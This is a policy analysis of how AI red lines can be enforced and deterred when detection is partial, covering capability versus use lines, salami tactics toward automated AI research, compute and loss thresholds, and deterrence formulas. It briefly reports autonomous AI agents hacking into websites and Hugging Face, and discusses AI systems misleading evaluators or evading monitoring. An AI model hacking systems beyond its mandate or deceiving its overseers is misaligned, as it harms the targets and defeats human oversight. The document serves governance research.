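# Deterring Violations of AI Red Lines When Detection Is Partial and Responses Are Limited

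## AI red lines and what it means to deter a violation

An AI red line is a stated prohibition on building a certain AI capability or on using AI in a certain way, with a response to follow if someone crosses it. Existing and proposed lines range from bans on AI systems that improve themselves without human approval to bans on apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The response may be a fine, loss of access to a market, a trade restriction or, between hostile states, sabotage. Deterring a violation means making the prospect of that response unattractive enough that nobody tries.

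The enforcer is the state, regulator or coalition that threatens the response. The actor is the state or company that the enforcer hopes to restrain. When rival states agree on a red line, each is both an enforcer and an actor.

### Capability lines and use lines

A capability line restricts what anyone may build an AI system to do. Examples include bans on fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors and no person approves the steps, and on systems that their operators cannot shut down. A use line restricts what people may do with a system, whatever its capabilities. Examples include a rule that no government may let an AI decide whether to fire nuclear weapons and a ban on social scoring, the rating of people by their conduct or character.

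An enforcer has much more time to detect a violation when a red line forbids building a capability than when it forbids a use. Building a forbidden capability usually takes a while and a great deal of computing power, so the enforcer has some chance of noticing before the work is done. An actor planning a forbidden use may already have everything it needs and can cross the line within hours.

Much of the writing on AI red lines separates how people use AI from how AI systems behave. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council, counts as behaviors the things an AI system must not do even when they would make a user's legitimate request easier to fulfill, such as spying through webcams. A behavior line becomes a capability line when it covers what a system can do rather than what it does. If the rule is that no system may copy itself,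 the violation comes with the first copy, but if no system may be able to copy itself, the violation comes earlier, when a developer trains one that could. The stricter rule gives the enforcer more time, but it also requires someone to test for an ability that the system may never have shown.

### How a threat deters

Deterrence by punishment means threatening to penalize an actor after a violation, for example with a fine for selling a forbidden system. Deterrence by denial means making a violation likely to fail, so that the actor sees no point in trying. Keeping advanced chips away from an actor that would need them for a forbidden project is one way to do this. Some threats both punish and deny, such as those in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that rival states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

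Russell and the other council members expect penalties afterwards to be the usual tool for use lines, and design requirements beforehand to matter more for behaviors. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil society post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that fines, liability and even criminal penalties "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control". This is too strong as a general claim, because a developer that expects to lose its license for building a forbidden system has a reason not to build it, whether or not anyone could repair the damage later. But a penalty does little to prevent an accident that the developer does not foresee, although it may make the developer more careful, and it does nothing if the violation would leave the enforcer too weak to respond. This second limit is why the response window matters,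 meaning the time between the start of a violation and the point at which a response can no longer undo its advantage.

A threat of punishment depends on a chain:

1. There is a line that the actor can recognize.
2. The enforcer notices the violation. The detection probability is the chance that it does, and that it does so early enough where timing matters.
3. The enforcer establishes who committed the violation, which is attribution.
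4. The enforcer responds.
5. The actor believes all of this beforehand. Credibility is the actor's belief that the enforcer can and will carry out the threatened response.

Enforcement can fail at several steps, and the failures compound. If an enforcer notices four in five violations, identifies the culprit in four in five of those, and follows through in four in five of the remaining cases, only about half of all violations meet a response. The actor decides based on its own estimate of the chance of a response, which may be higher or lower, so a bluff may deter it and a well-prepared enforcer may not.

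Monitoring can also produce false alarms, which indicate a violation when none took place. An enforcer that acts on false alarms punishes actors who complied. This weakens their reason to comply, because compliance no longer reliably protects them from the penalty.

### Why detection is partial and responses are limited

Software leaves few traces. A forbidden training run uses the same chips, buildings and electricity as a permitted one, and the finished model is a file that its owner can copy and move. Satellites can find a data center but cannot show what it is computing.

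Red lines on use can be even harder to verify. If an army launches a strike, an outside observer cannot tell whether an officer or a program made the decision, and even an observer inside the command post might struggle to tell. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds still formally keeps a human in the decision.

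Secrecy makes violations harder to detect. Companies guard their training methods as trade secrets, and armed forces guard their command procedures even more closely. An inspection thorough enough to confirm compliance would also reveal much of what an actor's rivals want to know, so actors tend to accept less inspection than good detection requires. Sometimes even the developer does not know whether its system complies. *AI governance through global red lines* argues that developers of today's large language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a given line, because the models' inner workings are so opaque. If so, an inspector could not confirm compliance even with full access to the company's records.

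A violation can be hard to attribute because an AI agent may act without anyone having ordered it to. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, and says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was underway. US and Chinese security experts warned in September 2026 that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either capital with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

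Even when an enforcer knows who did what, it usually holds back. A limited response stops short of what the enforcer could do, and a proportionate response is a limited response scaled to the gravity of the violation. The law sets some of these limits, for instance by capping fines. Others come from the harm a response would do to the enforcer. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and could threaten to tighten the restrictions, but American firms would lose sales and China would have more reason to replace the chips. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) quotes President Trump conceding the second point on November 20, 2026, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it may buy under license, according to a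 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. With so few orders, a threat to withhold those chips has little force.

Nuclear-armed states also fear escalation with each other. A state suspected of a violation may mistake the response for the start of an attack, especially if it did not commit the violation or does not know that its own system did.

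### Where the lines stand in December 2026

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading AI scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, published its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called the Beijing statement. It sets five red lines. No AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and take part. No system should act to increase its own power unduly, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines. This last line protects detection, which deterrence depends on and which a system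 that could fool its testers would prevent.

The scientists also outlined a way to enforce the red lines. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and a country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. None of this is binding. Whether OpenAI's hacking agents crossed the cyberattack line depends on how much harm they did, and the statement created no body that could decide this.

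Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations on September 22, 2025, with the backing of more than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organizers endorse no particular list, but they offer examples, such as a ban on giving AI nuclear launch authority. They imagine three layers of enforcement: a treaty, national regulators that can license and punish, and an international body that verifies compliance, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

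Governments are not going to meet that deadline. On November 24, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported. Three days earlier, UN-backed talks in Geneva on weapons that select and attack targets without human control had ended with an agreement to keep talking until 2028. Those talks run by consensus, so any country can block a result, including the countries with the most to gain from such weapons. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

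Companies have also set red lines. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Each company is both the actor bound by these limits and, for the most part, their enforcer. Occasionally a company upholds limits on a state's use of its AI. In early 2026, according to the Global Call's organizers, the AI developer Anthropic refused to give up the limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons in its $200 million contract with the US Department of War.

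The European Union has come closest to a complete chain. Its AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2, 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists manipulative or deceptive techniques, social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools among them, with some exceptions. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce this newest ban, and individuals can file complaints or go to court. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

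The new ban also shows how a legislator can combine the two kinds of line. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a system's capability alone does not breach the ban. A provider breaches it if it intends the system for such images, or if the system would foreseeably and reproducibly make them and lacks safeguards that reliably prevent it. A company may therefore sell a powerful image generator as long as it can show that its safeguards work. This moves part of the burden of detection from the regulator to the company.

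### The Trump-Xi understanding of November 19, 2026

The United States and China have had one red line since 2024, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. In September 2026 Xi and President Trump added a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The political scientist Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, pointed out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than arms control.

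Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", or super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Later in the interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An autonomous drone that picks a single target would cross the broader line but might not cross the narrower one.

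The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report does not mention military decisions. VOA did not find the understanding in any written statement released after the talks. On November 20, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" with Xi but did not give their content or timing.

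Neither government has published a way to check compliance. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. There is no public definition of a "major" operation or of human involvement, no inspection arrangement and no stated consequence for a violation. Attributing a major military operation to a state would usually be easy, but the other side could not see whether a person made the decision to launch it.

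An understanding of this kind may still do some good. Governments have their own reasons for not letting machines start wars, and a weak threat may be enough when they have little temptation to cross a line, but sometimes the temptation is stronger. Liao told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries. Requiring a human to approve each step slows that down. The temptation to remove the human would be strongest in a war, when the threat of a diplomatic protest or a new trade restriction would matter least.

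To deter an actor from crossing a red line, the penalty, discounted by the chance of escaping it, must look worse to the actor than giving up the gain. A developer that let its AI systems improve themselves, for example, might gain a lead that its competitors never close, and would weigh that lead against a fine it might never have to pay. A modest, uncertain penalty may not be enough to outweigh such a gain.

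## Where a red line is drawn and how clearly

The size of that gain depends partly on where the enforcer draws the line. A ban on fully automated AI research and a cap on the number of chips in a data center may both aim to prevent AI systems from improving themselves out of human control. But a lab can get most of the gain by coming very close to full automation, without breaking the ban. A chip cap would stop the lab much earlier, though it would also stop many harmless projects.

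### Conspicuous limits and salami tactics

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that enemies can observe a limit without a negotiated agreement if the limit is conspicuous. In the Korean War the United States largely refrained from bombing China across the Yalu River, and in the Second World War neither Germany nor the Western Allies used poison gas on the battlefield. Each side could expect the other to stop at the river, or at "no gas", because both could see the limit and no nearby alternative stood out as much. If both sides had tolerated a little gas, they would have had to settle how much, where and against whom, and either could have gone slightly further without clearly breaking the rule.

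Without a conspicuous limit, an actor can use what Schelling called salami tactics, taking what it wants in many small steps, none of them worth a response. Schelling's example is a child whose parents forbid it to go into the water. The child dangles its feet from the bank, then stands up in the shallows, then walks around a little, and each step differs little from what its parents have just allowed.

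A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose responding harms the enforcer by 5 units, and each of ten slices harms it by 1. Tolerating any one slice does less harm than responding to it, but tolerating all ten does 10 units of harm, twice as much as a response that would have ended the matter at the start. An enforcer that looks ahead should therefore respond to the first slice. To do so, it has to persuade its allies and its own public that nine more are coming, when its only evidence is a slice that looks trivial.

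The political scientist Dan Altman has studied how states exploit this. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), Altman counted 112 cases since 1918 in which states simply seized territory, against 13 in which a public threat made the other side hand it over. Altman's work on red lines finds that states get around lines that are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. All four flaws turn up in AI rules:

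- An arbitrary line has nothing to distinguish it from its neighbors. A limit on training a model with 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) is arbitrary because 1.1 × 10^26 is no more dangerous than 0.9 × 10^26.
- An imprecise line leaves it unclear which acts count, as with the "major" military operations in the Trump-Xi understanding.
- An incomplete line leaves open another route to the same gain.
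- An unverifiable line is one that an actor can cross without the enforcer being able to establish it.

A precise line can still have the last two flaws. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model for research aimed at making future models more capable. But the promise exempts safety, alignment and security work. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic itself decides what is exempt and that outsiders cannot observe whether it waits. Research on how to train models more reliably, for example, could plausibly count as either exempt work or research covered by the promise.

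### Approaching "fully automated AI research" in small steps

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja name fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion, as the activity most worth deterring. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting frontier AI development, responded to an earlier version of this proposal in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He argued that a line at full automation invites salami tactics, because AI's help to AI researchers grows smoothly and no single increase looks like a violation.

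A simple model shows how much an actor could gain before reaching the line. Suppose a lab has AI do half of its research work with no person involved, and raises that share five percentage points at a time. If AI does its share instantly and people take as long as before to do the rest, research runs at 1/(1 − *a*) times its normal pace, where *a* is the automated share.

| Automated share | Pace of research (normal = 1) | Added by this step |
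|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | |
| 55% | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 65% | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 100% | no longer limited by people | |

These figures are upper bounds because real researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run, and automating the thinking does not shorten the wait.

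An enforcer that applies a ban on fully automated AI research literally can act only when a lab automates the last step. By then the lab may have spent months at 95% automation, and three months at 20 times the normal pace would bring five years of ordinary progress without a violation. The lab may also never automate the last step. It can keep one employee to approve each result and argue that its research is not fully automated.

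Suppose the enforcer cares about the danger rather than the ban's wording, and considers a response worthwhile once automation gives the lab two extra years of progress per year, which is a pace of 3. If it judges each step separately, no step is large enough until the lab goes from 85% to 90%. If it adds up all the gains since the start, it has a case for acting at 70%, when the pace first exceeds 3. But at 70% the lab has not broken the ban as written, so the enforcer could justify a response only if it had said beforehand that it would judge the total gain, and from which starting point.

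An enforcer would also need to know the total, and some companies now publish figures that come close. OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor in mid-August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher, which would set its own research questions, by March 2028. There are no named stages between the two, so an enforcer would have to decide for itself where to draw the line.

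Anthropic grades its research work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led under 1% of the measured work in February 2026 and 26% in August, and that it did not work fully autonomously in any area. The share rose by an average of about four points a month, much like the steps in the example, and there is no sign that Anthropic was trying to approach a red line gradually. Ordinary competition can produce the same pattern as salami tactics, which makes it harder for an enforcer to treat any one step as defiance.

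The figure also shows that whether a company is in violation depends heavily on how the red line is defined. Anthropic is at zero for AL5 work, so it would not have violated a ban on that, but it would have been in violation of a ban on letting AI lead within months of the ban taking effect. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, criticized the company for overlooking the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before full automation. In the table, the pace of research already doubles at 50% automation.

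### Lines on the speed of research

If the danger lies in the pace of AI progress, the enforcer could define the red line as a rate. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set themselves thresholds of this kind. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on a rationalist forum, describes OpenAI's "Critical" threshold as progress at five times the usual rate, sustained for several months, and Anthropic's as twice the usual rate. The post objects that about three years' worth of progress, roughly what seven months at the fivefold pace would produce, could accumulate before OpenAI's threshold took effect. It also objects that OpenAI certifies its own compliance and has not defined the "generational improvement" whose speed it proposes to measure.

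Anthropic's lower threshold has already led to a dispute over whether the company has crossed it. METR spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR's Ajeya Cotra said that, on this evidence, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Because a threshold of two falls in the middle of METR's range, Anthropic could argue that it is below the threshold and a critic could argue that it is above, and neither would be obviously wrong.

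Outsiders cannot easily settle the question either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, citing the risk of helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were quite uncertain how to combine it. A foreign government relying on spies would have less evidence than METR, which had Anthropic's cooperation.

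### Proxies and the trouble with computing power

When enforcers cannot measure what they care about, they often regulate a measurable proxy. The most common proxy for an AI model's capabilities is the computing power used to train it. This proxy is useful because developers know the figure before training starts, large-scale training takes chips and electricity that are hard to hide, and for years models trained with more computing power were reliably more capable.

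The last of these advantages has weakened. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assumed developers would keep advancing by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as having models reason for longer before answering. A limit on pretraining is a clear example of Altman's incomplete line, because it does not cover these other ways of reaching the same capabilities.

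Many proposals and some laws rely on a threshold of 10^26 training operations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. That count includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on LessWrong. A reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the year's models. Even so, an enforcer that looked only above the threshold would have missed several of the most capable systems in the world.

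The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation, according to a report on the Chinese technology site ITHome, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more believable.

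Lowering the computing-power threshold helps for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a developer needs a sixth of the computing power to get the same result a year later. At that rate, better algorithms would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months, or sooner if AI speeds up the search for them, which is the development that a line on automated research is supposed to catch. An enforcer could lower the threshold on a schedule, but each cut would also bring in more small developers who pose no danger.

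OpenAI has suggested a different proxy. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. Labs would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike computing power, loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, but it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

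Kaplan's response used OpenAI's own models to show how much this leaves out. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, while their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index rose from 127 to 142.5 to 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit set between those loss figures would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also argued that a cap on pretraining alone could push labs toward smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. A loss limit would be hard to apply across labs too, because their loss figures are comparable only if they test on the same text and split it into pieces in the same way. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz) explains that Microsoft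 could compare its model with OpenAI's because it did both.

Kaplan prefers to combine capability scores taken after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI accelerates research, all checked by outside auditors inside the labs. This would close some of the gaps, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Timing is another problem, because an enforcer can count chips before a training run begins but can score a finished model only after the actor has it, when less time remains to respond.

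### Whether a line has to be precise

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think that deterrence needs exact lines. They point out that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody has specified what "sufficiently" means, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Laws also restrain people while using undefined words such as "reasonable". In their view, a state can start with a deliberately ambiguous line and sharpen it in continuing talks about how it would respond to particular developments. If talks fail, it can use a small early escalation to signal that the actor has gone too far. They concede that a threat triggered by "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague to usefully shape anyone's expectations.

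The power grid is weak evidence that vague red lines deter. Rivals may have left it alone because they had little to gain from an attack in peacetime, and a regional blackout is conspicuous in Schelling's sense, however vague the threat. A rise in a lab's automated share from 65% to 70% is neither visible nor dramatic. Law is a better comparison, but a vague term like "reasonable" works there because courts decide disputed cases and people gradually learn from the rulings what it covers. A national regulator could clarify a vague AI rule in the same way. The United States and China have no court to settle their disputes over a line, and each would interpret it in its own favor.

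In the worked example, ambiguity would restrain a cautious lab. If the enforcer says only that it will not tolerate a recursion, a lab at 60% does not know whether 70% would bring sabotage, and it may stop sooner than a precise line would have required. A lab that expects a decisive lead from further automation has good reason to try 65%, and if nothing happens, it learns that 65% is safe. The line becomes clearer over time, as Hendrycks and Khoja predict, but if the enforcer stays silent, the lab determines where it falls. Their approach requires the enforcer to object early, with measures mild enough to justify against a lab that has broken no explicit rule. It could lodge a diplomatic protest or delay chip licenses, but if its only threat is a strike on a data center, it could hardly use that over a move from 60% to 65%.

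Abecassis sets stricter conditions. An actor must not be able to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, and the enforcer must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. A ban on full automation fails the first condition, since a lab at 95% automation already has most of what the enforcer fears, and the METR assessment suggests that the ban would have difficulty meeting the second. Abecassis also argues that MAIM is circular. Its proponents expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals into accepting inspections, but without inspections the enforcer cannot tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states already spy on each other's AI projects, and that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. On their view, inspections could then grow out of the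 initial standoff and support earlier and finer lines. Both sides agree that earlier lines would be useful, but they disagree about whether an enforcer can begin with a late, blurry one.

Abecassis would begin with the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. For the lab in the example, a cap on computing power would depend on a count of chips rather than on the share of its research done by AI, which nobody outside can determine. The cap would also hold up better than a threshold for single training runs. The Claude models that stayed under 10^26 operations show that a capable model can be trained with relatively little computing power, but a lab that automates its research also needs computing power to run its agents and their experiments. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once in August 2026. The cap would have to cover all of a lab's sites together,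 or the lab could spread its chips across many small ones.

Such a line would also hold back medical research and other projects that nobody wants to deter, as Abecassis accepts when he describes the aim as forestalling advanced AI development altogether. It may also come late. The United States and China already have very large data centers, and a cap below their present size would require them to give something up. Schelling used the term compellence for making an actor do something rather than refrain from it. He considered it harder than deterrence, partly because the actor has to give way in public. A cap above the present size would avoid that problem, but enough computing power for automated research may already exist below such a cap.

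## How likely and how early detection must be

An enforcer will miss some violations wherever it draws a red line. Its threat can still deter, because an actor considering a violation cannot know whether the enforcer will detect it. How many violations the enforcer can miss and still deter others depends on how much an actor would gain from a violation, how much the response would hurt that actor, and whether the response would come early enough to take away the gain.

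### The deterrence condition

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offense when they expect more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. In Becker's formula, an offender always keeps the gain and is penalized only if convicted. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the offense is worth the gain, minus the penalty multiplied by the chance of conviction.

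The same reasoning applies to an AI red line. Let *G* be what the actor gains from a violation that nobody notices, compared with complying. Let *L* be what the enforcer's response costs the actor, and *p* the probability that the response comes. If the response comes too late to take back the gain, the actor gets *G* for certain and expects to pay *p* × *L*. Violating is then no better than complying when

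*p* ≥ *G*/*L*.

If *L* is smaller than *G*, detection cannot deter, because the actor would cross the line even if it were certain to incur *L*.

Now suppose that the response comes in time to cancel the gain, for instance because the enforcer shuts a project down before it produces anything. The actor gets *G* with probability 1 − *p*, and with probability *p* it gets nothing and loses *L*. Violating is no better than complying when (1 − *p*) × *G* ≤ *p* × *L*, which rearranges to

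*p* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*).

As long as the response imposes some loss on the actor, this threshold is below 1, so detection need not be certain to deter a violation, even one with a very large gain.

| Gain (*G*) | Cost of response (*L*) | Detection needed if the response is in time | Detection needed if it is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 33% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 83% | impossible |

With a gain of 100, late detection only raises the share of violators the enforcer must catch from a third to a half. With a gain of 1,000 and the same response, deterrence fails if detection comes late, however much the enforcer spends on monitoring.

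Rearranging the formulas for *L* shows that, at a given detection probability, a late response has to impose a loss of *G*/*p* on the actor, while a timely one has to impose only *G*/*p* − *G*. Responding in time therefore deters as much as adding the whole gain to the penalty. Becker pointed out that if offenders care only about the average outcome, society can save on police and courts by catching fewer of them and punishing them harder. When the response is limited, the enforcer can't make that trade and has to detect more violations, or detect them sooner.

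The formulas leave out several factors that change the required *p*. A government that fears losses more than it values equal gains would comply at a lower *p*, while one that seeks risk would need a higher *p*. False alarms would also raise the threshold. The chance of detection must be higher than *p*, because *p* is the probability of a response and some detected violations don't lead to one. If attribution and follow-through each succeed 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, only 64% of detections lead to a response. The enforcer would then have to detect 52% of violations to reach a 33% chance of a timely response, and could not reach 83% even by detecting every violation.

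In practice, some detections come early enough to deny the actor its gain, and others come too late. Suppose the gain is 1,000, the response imposes a loss of 200, and the enforcer eventually detects every violation. The actor is certain to lose 200, so it holds back only if its chance of keeping the 1,000 is at most one in five. The enforcer must catch at least 80% of violations in time. Detecting all the rest later lowers this requirement by only about three percentage points, from 83%.

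### Lasting gains and repeated gains

A capability line typically has to deter developers like the one that stands to gain 1,000. Even after paying a fine, a lab that secretly automates its research for a year keeps what it learned. A court can order it to delete a model, but its researchers will still know how they built it. When penalties can't take back the gain, the enforcer has to detect the violation and finish responding within the response window.

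An enforcer of a capability line gets many chances to notice a violation. Suppose a forbidden project takes 12 months and the enforcer has the same chance of noticing it each month. To have an 83% chance of detecting it by the end, the enforcer needs about a 14% chance each month. If the project takes only six months, it needs about 26%. Halving the project's length therefore nearly doubles the monthly chance of detection that deterrence requires.

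The gains from crossing a use line are often small and repeated. Suppose a company earns 10 a month from a banned use, such as reading employees' emotions at work, and a regulator has a 10% chance of noticing each month. This is the late case, because the company keeps what it has already earned. It earns 100 on average before the regulator notices, so a fine of 100 deters it, but with a fine of only 30 it would carry on. The company has a 28% chance of going unnoticed for a whole year, but the regulator loses little by catching it in the eighth month instead of the first. A regulator that bases the fine on one month's gain will set it much too low.

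Some uses do not fit this pattern, such as letting a machine launch a major military operation. A state could gain a great deal from that within hours, before any foreign government could detect the violation and respond. Deterrence then depends on the late condition, in which the response must do the violator more harm than the whole gain is worth. The United States and China have not said what the response would be.

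### A pause between two rivals

The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to an agreement between two rival powers to pause frontier AI. Gan offers the model as a test for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause for five years starting in 2035.

In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind it both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. At a public review date, each government decides whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret. A government that advances cannot reverse that decision before the outcome.

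Gan assigns each country a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for sole strategic control. When neither side gets ahead, each expects half the value of control, so survival and control together are worth 3 to each. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A catastrophe destroys everything of value and becomes more likely as more countries advance.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
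|---|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the rival does not answer | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. If the rival pauses, a side gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Without monitoring, both advance and each gets 1.0.

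While one country cheats, monitoring turns up evidence at random, at a steady average monthly rate that depends on how much the two countries spend on it. If evidence turns up within the response window, the other country can restart its own program, and the outcome becomes a race. The response is limited to resuming what that country had agreed to stop, and nobody is fined or loses a data center.

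A country that cheats gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 if it is caught in time. Because a timely restart cancels the gain, the detection probability needed to deter cheating is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

The response window at the start of the pause is 12 months, the time a cheating follower would need to catch up with a leader that stands still. This is twice the follower's six-month lag because the follower makes most of its early progress (81%, according to Gan) by absorbing the leader's methods, and as the gap closes it has less to absorb and must rely on its own slower research. Gan simply assumes the same 12-month window when the leader cheats.

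A 32% chance of detection within 12 months requires an average of 0.032 detections a month. At that rate, a secret program left running would go unnoticed for 31 months on average. Such lax monitoring is enough to deter a cheater because it would lose more from early detection than it could gain by cheating, and it cannot know when detection will come.

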